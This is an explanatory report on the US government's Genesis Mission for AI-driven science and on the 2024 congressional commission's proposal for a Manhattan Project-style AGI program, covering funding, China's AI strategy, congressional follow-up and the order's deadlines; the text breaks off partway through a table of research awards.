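# The Genesis Mission and the Proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

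## What are the Genesis Mission and the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI?

The Genesis Mission is a US government program that applies artificial intelligence (AI) to scientific research. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. The "Manhattan Project for AGI" is a proposal from an advisory commission, which urged Congress in November 2024 to fund a program to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. The two are easily confused because backers of both have invoked the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs.

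The proposal is the first key recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created this bipartisan commission in October 2000 to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security. It can only advise Congress and has no power to spend money or make law. All 12 members voted for the 2024 report, which the commission sent to the leaders of both chambers on November 19. Most of its 32 recommendations deal with familiar China issues such as export controls and cheap imports, so the AGI program stands out. The commissioners asked Congress to support the program with multiyear contracts for AI and cloud companies and a top-priority rating for their supplies.

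In Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump directed Energy Secretary Chris Wright to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of computers, data, AI models and laboratory tools, and to pick at least 20 scientific challenges for researchers to work on with it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies. Wright put Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, in charge of the mission, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The department also set a target, not included in the order, of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

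The commission advised Congress to pursue AGI and wanted the United States to acquire it first. Trump's order directs the use of AI to produce scientific results in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The order mentions neither AGI nor the commission, so its text gives no basis for treating Genesis as Congress's or the president's response to the 2024 recommendation.

The main dates are these:

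- November 19, 2024: the commission sends its report to Congress.
- February 28, 2025: Wright announces the start of "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.
- November 24, 2025: Trump signs the Genesis order. The Federal Register publishes it four days later.
- February 2026: the Energy Department names 26 challenges, as MeriTalk's *DOE to Unveil First Genesis Mission Awards July 22* (2026) recounts.
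- July 22, 2026: at a summit in Washington, officials play a recorded demonstration of the platform and announce 278 awards to research teams, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.
- July 2026: the program spreads to more than 15 agencies, with over $5 billion in federal commitments, a figure from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).
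- September 29, 2026: Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence".

### The 1940s program and the people who invoke it

The Manhattan Project was the secret US program that developed the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US Army took charge of it in 1942, and General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers directed it from that September. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer headed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. Plants at Oak Ridge enriched uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan the next month. At the start of 1947 the Army handed the work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, an ancestor of today's Department of Energy.

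That ancestry helps explain why energy officials so readily compare AI to the Manhattan Project. On February 24, 2025, three weeks into the job, Wright called AI the next Manhattan Project outside Oppenheimer's old house, according to Laskey's report for the local paper, *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*. Four days later at Oak Ridge, he said, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," as quoted in WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, and added that the United States had to win this race as it had won the first.

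Wright used the term "Manhattan Project" loosely. He was at Oak Ridge for a day on which more than 1,000 government scientists tried out frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time, which private companies train. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, stood beside him. On the same visit, Wright promised to promote nuclear power at Oak Ridge, mainly to supply AI with electricity. By that summer he was writing on X that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project". The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported the post alongside Trump's announcement of $92 billion in private data center and energy investment. In this usage, the "project" is more or less the whole American AI industry and its power supply, rather than a single program. The Genesis Mission did not yet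 exist.

The commissioners had used the comparison more narrowly. They wanted Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. That is at least the same kind of effort as the wartime Manhattan Project, in which a government tried to get a particular technology before a rival did.

Trump's order contains a third version, a call for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The phrase appears in the opening statement of purpose. It gives no instructions and does not address size, cost or secrecy. Other officials invoked the Apollo Program the same day. The White House's web announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, describes Genesis as "Inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program", the civilian effort that put astronauts on the Moon, and does not mention the Manhattan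 Project. The White House's longer *Fact Sheet* (2025) mentions neither project. Wright named both in his department's release. Kratsios told reporters that Genesis was the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, according to Scientific American.

Genesis resembles both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Its stated work is mostly civilian science, conducted in public with universities and companies, which is closer to Apollo. But the Energy Department also intends to use it for the nuclear stockpile and defense materials. Trump's order compared Genesis to the earlier programs only in urgency and ambition. In June 2026, the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, went further and called Genesis "on par with" both, a claim that can be tested by comparing the programs' spending and legal powers.

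In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) cites both the commission and Wright as examples of a habit of making such comparisons, which she thinks has led AI policy astray. She does credit the wider nuclear analogy with drawing attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president with sole power to launch nuclear weapons or a chief executive who decides to release an AI model.

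### Where federal money comes from

The US Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, a law by which Congress allows an agency to spend a stated sum. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2022), a guide for members of Congress, describes the yearly routine. The president sends Congress a budget request, due by the first Monday in February. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each split the work among 12 subcommittees, one of which covers energy and water, including most of the Energy Department. The subcommittees question officials and draft bills. Both chambers must then agree on one text, which goes to the president to sign. Each fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2027 started on October 1, 2026.

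The request often influences what Congress does, but it has no legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (2020) describes it as "only a request".

Congress often misses the October deadline and then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually at about the previous year's funding level and without room for new programs. Congress can also provide money outside the yearly bills through reconciliation, a procedure for certain tax and spending laws. The House and Senate must first adopt a joint budget plan with instructions for reconciliation. The Senate can then pass the law by simple majority, without the 60 votes it normally needs to end debate. Money from a reconciliation law adds to what the yearly bills provide, so a tally of only those bills can miss some of it.

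A president can use an executive order to direct how agencies spend money Congress has already given them, within the purposes set by law, but he cannot add to it. Agencies may not sign contracts in expectation of a future appropriation. Congress first banned that in 1870, after agencies had run up bills that lawmakers felt obliged to pay. Trump included this limit in his order, making all of it "subject to the availability of appropriations". A day after the signing, the science reporter Lindsay McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that the order "does not commit any funding to the project".

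The money an agency commits to Genesis may be new, which raises the agency's total, or redirected from work it already funded. The commitments of July 2026 also include datasets and the use of research facilities. Companies have promised a further $2.5 billion in in-kind contributions, such as computing time and access to models, rather than cash.

Funding for fiscal 2027 was still unsettled in late 2026. The White House had requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Both chambers rejected that request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and had passed no alternative by the Genesis Mission's first anniversary. The department was operating under a continuing resolution due to expire on December 11. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was keeping the program from having the impact it should.

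The commission made its proposal to Congress, which could fund the project but did not have to act on it. Trump could order his agencies to act immediately, but only with the resources they already had.

### Four measures of a mobilization

The White House called Genesis a "historic mobilization of resources". In the sense that applies to the 1940s, a mobilization is a state effort that directs a large part of a country's resources to one goal. Four measures help to judge whether a program is a mobilization in this sense.

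One difference is whether the project has a single goal. The original Manhattan Project had to produce a usable bomb, and success would be obvious. A project to build AGI would also have a single goal, though it would be much harder to agree on when it had been reached. Genesis has a list of challenges that officials revise each year.

Spending as a share of the economy is the fairest way to compare sums across 80 years. Prices have risen many times since 1945 and the country produces far more, so an enormous-sounding sum today may represent a much smaller effort than a modest-looking one from the war.

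Another issue is whether the government can legally put its own orders ahead of other customers' or make a company work for it. The main tool for this today is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The priority system based on the act gives the most urgent orders a "DX" rating, which the commissioners wanted for AI supplies. Trump's order does not invoke the act and relies instead on voluntary agreements with companies.

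Finally, central direction means that one person or office can decide what the participants work on and move people and money accordingly. Groves had that authority over the atomic bomb project. Under the Genesis order, the Energy Secretary sets priorities inside his own department, while Kratsios coordinates agencies that keep their own missions and budgets.

None of the four measures is enough alone. Private companies now spend heavily on AI, for example, but they compete with each other and nobody directs them. The measures also leave out secrecy and speed, which mattered a great deal in the war. Trump's comparison is strongest on speed, since he gave the Energy Department a series of deadlines between 60 and 270 days after signing the order, though a program with tight deadlines can still be small.

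### "Super Intelligence" in official documents

Government statements about Genesis from late 2026 use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" because of an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order requires federal agencies to make this change in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* has the full text. A week earlier, Trump had complained at the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

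The new name, SI, covers the same things as AI because Trump's order gives it the existing federal definition of AI. That definition is roughly a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual surroundings, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Agencies don't have to rewrite older documents, so the Genesis order still uses "AI" throughout. Trump also gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition to match the name.

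AI researchers use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a hypothetical later stage in which machines outdo people in every domain. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* places it beyond AGI. An awards report from November 2026, *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*, describes Executive Order 14363 as setting up a national effort "to harness superintelligence", though the 2025 text of the order uses the word "AI". A reader who took "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense would conclude that Trump had ordered something more ambitious than the commission's AGI program.

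## What did the 2024 commission recommend, and what did Congress do with it?

The commission (USCC) proposed an AGI program in about 130 words. The proposal is the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), the technology chapter of the commission's annual report. It is also first among the report's ten key recommendations, which the members chose by vote, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024).

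The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which they defined as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive domain that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". They asked Congress to give the executive branch money and "broad multiyear contracting authority" for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Agencies usually sign contracts against a single year's appropriation. This authority would let them promise a company several years of work at once, which matters a lot to a company deciding whether to build a data center. The commissioners also asked Congress to have the secretary of defense put a DX rating on "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that suppliers would have to fill the program's orders first.

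A system that only matched an ordinary person at every task would meet the first half of the definition but not the second. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed this out on the day of the release, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, and added that it wasn't clear what achieving the goal would mean. The wording also seems to have changed late in the process. MeriTalk and the policy analyst Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, both quoted a version in which AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the text on the commission's website uses "surpass".

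The commissioners named no budget or deadline for the program, and did not say which agency would run it or where. They set no safety conditions and left open whether the government or the companies would own the result. On scale, they said only that spending should proceed "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". They were more specific about much smaller proposals in the same chapter, such as having the Department of Health and Human Services vet Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies and having the White House science office draw up a supply chain roadmap for quantum technology. The only official they mentioned for AGI was the secretary of defense, whose only role would be to assign the priority ratings.

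Ball listed many questions that the commissioners had not addressed. Who would lead the project? Would the government merge the top AI companies, and if so, who would choose between their competing technical approaches? Could the many foreign citizens who work at these companies take part? Would the military release AGI to the public or keep it for the government? He thought the proposal was an open-ended commitment that could conceivably cost hundreds of billions of dollars within a few years.

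Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea to the others, answered some of this in an interview with Axios (2025) the following February. He said the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. But the wartime contractors ran plants that the government owned, and they made a product that only the government could have. AI companies own their models and sell access to almost anyone, so a contract by itself wouldn't settle who controls AGI. When Axios asked about the danger of people losing control of it, Kuiken agreed that there were "definitely risks along the way" but said he would still rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government.

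### The evidence the commissioners had

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported to congressional leaders that it held six public hearings in 2024, with 59 expert witnesses. The technology chapter draws on one of these, which Helberg and commissioner Michael Wessel chaired on February 1, 2024. The agenda for the USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) lists nine witnesses on three panels, which covered the risks of Chinese information technology in the United States, China's military use of AI and quantum technology, and China's progress in commercial applications. Most of the witnesses came from think tanks such as the RAND Corporation, and the others included a lawyer and the head of a security company. None of them came from a company that trains frontier models, and none of the panels was about AGI.

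The chapter gives a fairly reassuring picture of the AI competition. The commissioners concluded that China was "having mixed success", while the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and AI models. They cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. In February 2024, more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the New York Times that Chinese companies trailed American ones by at least a year in AI models. That April, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put the gap at two years or more. But by June, analysts thought that models from the Chinese companies Baidu and Zhipu had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures, although they expected OpenAI to move ahead again soon.

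The commissioners also described the Chinese government's work on AI. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat the top Chinese player at the board game Go, and two months later China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2023 Chinese government departments set a target of raising the country's computing power by half within two years. By June 2024 the government had put about $6.2 billion into a network of data centers in the western provinces, and other sources, including private companies, had put in over $28 billion more. This network is probably the closest thing in the chapter to a Chinese Manhattan Project for AI, but it is general computing infrastructure, which the government also wants for regional development and what it calls the digital economy.

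Some of the evidence in the chapter suggests that China is not putting the race to AGI above all else. Chinese regulators require companies to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that the answers are politically "safe". Companies must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The commissioners thought these rules risked holding back China's AI ambitions.

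So the commissioners had plenty of evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but little that bore on AGI. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, went further than the chapter, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that the United States had to take this extremely seriously. He argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power. His practical suggestions were more modest. In the Reuters story, as ThePrint ran it, he called energy a significant bottleneck for training large models and suggested that a public-private partnership could speed up permits for data centers. Congress could speed up permits without an AGI program.

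### Was China racing to AGI?

Lovely mainly criticized Helberg's remark about China's race toward AGI. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in the recommendation, and concluded that the report contained no evidence for what Helberg had told Reuters. Ball found the same thing. He thought the passage read "like an insertion rather than an integral part of the report", and guessed that some of its authors had floated it as a trial balloon. Kuiken's later remark that he had put the idea on the table fits this guess reasonably well, though all 12 members voted for the report.

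Lovely argued that China's official plans looked like ordinary industrial policy, though he did not claim that China definitely wasn't racing to build AGI. The 2017 plan set a 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry, which he put at about $190 billion. He compared this with a market forecast of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States in the same year. A government that expected AGI by 2030 would surely have expected far more money from it. Lovely also noted that the plan calls for AI laws and ethical norms. He cited a Communist Party document from July 2024, which the China specialist Matt Sheehan considered the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. Lovely was cautious about all this evidence, since leaders have good reasons to sound more cooperative than they are.

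He also pointed out technical mistakes in the chapter. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and claims that generative AI models "transmit algorithms into text". These mistakes are not evidence about China's intentions, but they suggest that no one with a close knowledge of the field had reviewed the chapter before the commissioners asked Congress for a wartime-style program on the subject.

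Lovely's article also reprints a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern about the physicist Steve Hsu's impressions of China. By Gwern's account, Hsu had long talked up China's scientific prospects, but he came away from meetings with Chinese investors, officials and researchers thinking that China was not racing. People there expected Americans to take the risks, and thought China could catch up within a few years and make most of the money. They also thought nobody would spend a billion dollars on training one model without explicit backing from China's top leaders. This account is second-hand and reflects one person's contacts, but it is evidence about intentions, which the chapter mostly lacks.

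Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. The closest thing to a reply came from Kuiken in the Axios interview, though he did not really address the evidence. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to "assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how far China had got, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to tell them that it was ahead. This argument would justify an American program as a precaution whether or not China was racing in 2024, as long as it might be doing so in secret. One could reasonably accept it and still think that Helberg had no grounds for his statement.

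The commission may also have had secret evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The commissioners received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex. But neither Helberg nor Kuiken pointed to any such evidence in these interviews, and Kuiken's advice not to rely on the intelligence agencies would be strange if those agencies had already found it.

Two months after the report came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones despite US restrictions on chip exports. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair at the time, told Axios that the timing was helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. R1 certainly weakened the more dismissive estimates of Chinese ability, such as Tsai's two-year gap, but it was much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government wanted.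 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his company's goal, but so have the heads of several American AI companies, and their statements don't prove that the US government has an AGI program.

The best public evidence about Beijing's aims comes from the commission's own staff. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a commission working paper, found that China had organized its AI policy around spreading the technology through the whole economy, with mostly open models that other people can download and adapt. In August 2025 the State Council made this the central principle of its "AI+ Initiative", which sets targets for using AI in areas such as industry, science and public services.

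Luong also explained that a translation problem may have misled some people. Chinese officials write about 通用人工智能, which translators often render as "artificial general intelligence". The officials mean AI with broad abilities, which Luong calls "general AI", and don't define it by comparison with human intelligence. They tie it to goals such as higher manufacturing productivity. An American who read the documents only in translation could easily conclude that the Chinese government had announced a race to AGI.

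The spending figures she collected are also hard to reconcile with a Chinese crash program. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Bank of America's estimate for China was $98 billion, still less than a third of the American figure. By Luong's figures, xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese model she lists.

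Luong left open whether China prefers this strategy or is making the best of its shortage of chips. UA.News' *US Commission* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, reports that the commissioners concluded in November 2026 that the gap in computing power was still significant, mainly because of American export controls. This makes the second explanation more plausible. If it's right, Beijing might change course once it had enough chips, so we can't infer from evidence from 2025 and 2026 what China would do without the controls.

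The picture of a single national race also overlooks competition within China. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, noted that China's plan to lead the world by 2030 comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI, and contrasted this plan with the brutal competition among Chinese AI companies. A state can direct a project like the atomic bomb because it decides who works on what. Companies trying to put each other out of business are harder to direct, even when provincial governments provide them with cheap electricity, as they do for some Chinese data centers.

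The public evidence doesn't support Helberg's claim. China was racing to catch up with American companies and to put AI to use, and some Chinese developers wanted to build AGI, but nobody has produced good evidence of a state program to build it before the United States.

### What Congress did

Congress did not establish the AGI program, and neither chamber has voted on a bill to create one. When Axios interviewed Kuiken and Schriver in February 2025, the commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and administration officials, and Congress was mostly busy with reconciliation. The commission had its own hearing planned for that week, on China's manufacturing strategy.

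Congress did more with the commission's second key recommendation, which was to end the "de minimis" exemption that let packages worth less than $800 enter the country duty-free. The reconciliation law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, repealed the exemption with effect from July 2027. Many others had also wanted the repeal, so it was not solely the commission's doing. The recommendation was also easier to put into a bill because it changed a specific section of an existing tariff law, whereas anyone drafting a bill for the AGI program would first have had to design the program.

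Congress has come closest to legislating on AGI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law, which Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1535 requires the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must study AI systems more advanced than any that exist now, including the technologies that could lead to AGI, and work out how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern them. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

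This is a planning exercise inside one department. It gives nobody the authority to build AGI or sign multiyear contracts for it, and an authorization act doesn't provide money. Still, the committee has to consider risks and governance, which the commissioners left out of their recommendation. If Congress ever considers a national AGI program, the committee's report will probably be a more useful starting point than the commission's 130-word recommendation.

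By late 2026, members of Congress who worried about Chinese AI were mostly worried about a different problem, dependence on Chinese models. In a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) posted in November, the chairmen compared these models to the network equipment of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Small American carriers had bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The models are "open-weight", which means that their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run them. The House investigators say that China is distributing them to make other countries dependent on its technology, and that much of its apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

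That second finding, if it's right, weakens the idea of a Chinese race to AGI. A developer that relies on copying needs someone ahead to copy from, so it can stay close behind the leader but will struggle to get there first. The five findings concern dependence, cost and security, not AGI. The investigators did call for government action, under the heading "Build the American Alternative". They had found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers wanted, a much more practical problem than acquiring AGI.

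Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so the next Congress will have different leaders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that incoming chairs were promising to investigate AI companies, data centers and chip sales. It also described a bipartisan push to put stricter chip export controls into the year-end defense bill. That push is much closer to the commission's fourth key recommendation of 2024, to make export controls more effective, than to its first.

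### The commission's later reports

AI had been the subject of the commission's first recommendation in 2024, but the commission did not repeat the AGI proposal in 2025. Its report that November had 28 recommendations, and the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a plan to combine the government's scattered export control and sanctions offices. The list follows the order of the chapters, so this wasn't necessarily the top priority. The call for a big new technology program was now mainly about quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the commissioners warned of the power that would go to "Whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)".

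The commission also made recommendations about robots and other autonomous machines. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it called for investigating Chinese companies for selling robots below cost, American leadership in setting technical standards, and wider export controls. The commission usually recommends measures like these for dealing with China.

The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on November 18 and includes a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, reports 30 recommendations but mentions no AGI program. The commissioners want independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. They also want companies that export advanced AI chips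 to China to certify that the sales won't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs.

One plausible explanation for this is that the program came to look unnecessary, since Bloomberg Intelligence expected the four big American technology companies to spend more than $400 billion on AI in 2026 without it. The program's main advocate has not left, as Schriver now chairs the commission and Kuiken is his vice chair.

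## What does the Genesis Mission order require, and what was done in its first year?

Executive Order 14363 consists mostly of instructions to Wright, who must build the platform and choose the challenges, and to Kratsios, who has "general leadership" of the mission. Kratsios works with other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates federal science policy. Because of this split, the White House described Genesis in July 2026 as "led by the White House", while the Energy Department and most reporters treat it as the department's own program. The order supports either description, but Gil does the day-to-day work, under a clause that lets Wright delegate it to a senior political appointee.

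The only real obligation on other agencies is that those taking part must use the platform for research on the challenges, as far as their budgets and governing laws allow. Trump did not say which agencies must take part, and he asked Kratsios to convene only "relevant and interested" ones, so participation is in effect voluntary.

### The platform

In the White House's *Executive Order 14363—Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the American Science and Security Platform has six parts:

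- high-performance computing, both on the national laboratories' supercomputers and on secure cloud services
- AI frameworks, including agents (programs that carry out a task of several steps on their own) that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work
- computational tools, such as predictive models, simulations and software for optimizing designs
- foundation models for particular scientific fields, meaning large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks
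- secure access to datasets, including federal, open and privately owned ones, as well as synthetic data that the department generates on its own computers
- tools for running experiments and manufacturing with little human intervention, such as robotic laboratories

These parts are meant to work in a loop. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory already do something like this on a small scale, according to a Department of Energy page on the challenges. Their AI agents plan a chemical process for separating a valuable metal from a mixture, learn from the results, and choose better conditions for the next experiment. The researchers have recovered magnesium from the salty water that oil and gas wells bring up, and samarium from old magnets. The department expects this approach to shorten a search that now takes months or years to days. The laboratory built the system on its own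 software, but with a shared platform, a chemist at a small university could in principle do the same without building a system.

### The deadlines and what happened

Trump attached dates to six of Wright's tasks.

| Deadline | Date | What Wright had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | Send Kratsios a list of at least 20 challenges |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networking available to the mission |
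| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add outside data securely |
| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review which laboratories and production sites can run AI-directed experiments and manufacturing |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | "Seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability on at least one challenge |
| One year | November 24, 2026 | Send the president a report, and another every year after that |

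The Energy Department published its list of 26 challenges on February 12, according to a same-day update to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026). Although this was 20 days after the first deadline, Wright may still have been on time, since the order required him only to send the list to Kratsios. Kratsios then had 30 days to review it and coordinate an expanded list with other agencies. If Wright submitted his list on January 23, the expanded list was due on February 22. It came out five months after that date, at the July summit.

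Outsiders can't easily check the 90-day and 120-day tasks because Trump did not require Wright to publish the results. On security, Gil said in February, in an interview for FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, that teams were using AI to attack their own systems, fixing the weaknesses they found and trying again. On the data, he told FedScoop in November that teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to standard, but that "a huge amount of effort" remained. A dataset that anyone can download may still be useless for training a model, for example if nobody recorded the instrument settings. Identifying the first datasets, which Trump told Wright to do by March, was therefore much easier than making them usable.

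The review of what existing robotic laboratories can do was due on July 22, the day of the summit. Officials announced plans for such laboratories that day, but the plans don't cover the abilities of existing ones. Under one plan, the Energy Department and three other agencies would build sites that scientists anywhere in the country could run remotely. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, said it would set up 20 test beds for Genesis experiments.

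The August deadline mattered most because it was the first that required a working platform. The order doesn't define "initial operating capability", a term from military procurement that usually means a first group of users can operate a new system, even if it is incomplete.

The department's main attempt to show one was the demonstration at the summit. After several delays and false starts, the audience saw a recorded video, and some attendees told FedScoop they felt slightly let down that it wasn't live. The video showed a researcher choosing an AI model through a "Model Access Gateway", generating a key and starting work without waiting for a purchase to go through. The platform also has a single sign-on, so staff at any partner institution can use the login they already have. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory called the single sign-on an administrative challenge as well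 as a technical one. Other features, such as access to the laboratories' datasets and simulation agents, had been promised but not yet delivered.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had announced another candidate four weeks earlier. Its engineers had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to design and build Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle, faster and more cheaply than usual. NNSA (2026) called it "the first tangible demonstration of the platform".

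On a generous reading, Wright met the deadline early. A stricter test would be whether outside researchers were using the platform on one of the challenges by August 21, and neither the video nor Aires Tide showed that. When the department announced the awards in July, it said that the winning teams "will gain access" to the platform. Gil discussed the summit at length in the Department of Energy newsletter he sent a week or two after the deadline, but he did not claim the milestone. Even if Wright missed the deadline, it would be hard to call that a violation, since Trump asked him only to "seek" to demonstrate the capability.

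People were using at least part of the platform by November. The department's challenges page describes URSA, a set of AI agents from Los Alamos National Laboratory that plan research, write and run code, and summarize papers. The laboratory has adapted URSA for the platform, where researchers are applying it to the challenges. Gil's newsletter announced a new plan to supply the foundation models as open-weight scientific models. The department is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with a company called Arcee. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* calls the platform "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built", but in early December the department's main Genesis page still said the mission "is building" it, which seems more accurate.

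The last deadline was for Wright's annual report to the president, which he must submit through Kratsios and the White House budget director. It has to cover the platform's status and users, the integration of the laboratories, research results, partnerships with companies, and any new powers or help he needs. The order does not require him to publish it. Gil's office issued a progress report for the anniversary, and Gil wrote a letter to colleagues about the year. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* summarizes both but does not mention a report to the president. Wright may have sent one privately, but there was no public sign of it by early December.

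Trump set no deadline for some other tasks, such as starting fellowships for young researchers at the national laboratories. Gil's office has announced a pilot of a four-year doctoral program in AI and a core field of science or engineering. The department's wider aim is to prepare 100,000 science and technology professionals over the next decade.

### From 26 challenges to 33

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* set out the February list of 26 challenges. By the count of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science policy, eight were in basic science, seven were about cutting costs in areas from house building to radioactive waste cleanup, six were about national security, and most of the remaining five dealt with manufacturing. The think tank found that the department had largely drawn the challenges from research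 already under way at its 17 national laboratories. That was a sensible way to produce a list in 60 days, but it also means that some results would have come without Genesis.

By July the list had grown to 33, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The article counted 20 participating agencies, while the White House said "more than 15". Among the newcomers, the Department of Health and Human Services wants to find the causes of chronic disease and treat childhood cancers, and NASA wants AI to search more than 150 petabytes of data from its telescopes and spacecraft. The Department of Veterans Affairs will use the Energy Department's supercomputers with its own health records and genetic data to predict disease earlier. The two departments have worked together on this since 2016, so Genesis has again taken in an existing program. A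 few of the February titles were no longer on the list, including one on digitizing old nuclear records.

Only some of the challenges have measurable targets. The July list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, sets goals of improving the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10% and halving the time it takes to bring a new drug to patients within ten years. The fusion challenge would "accelerate delivery" of fusion power but gives no date. The waste cleanup challenge cites an estimated $540 billion liability but aims only for a "significant" reduction.

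### The research projects

The department invited research teams to apply in March and received more than 5,000 proposals, a record for one of its funding calls. It selected fewer than 6% of them. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) gives a breakdown of the first 278:

| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
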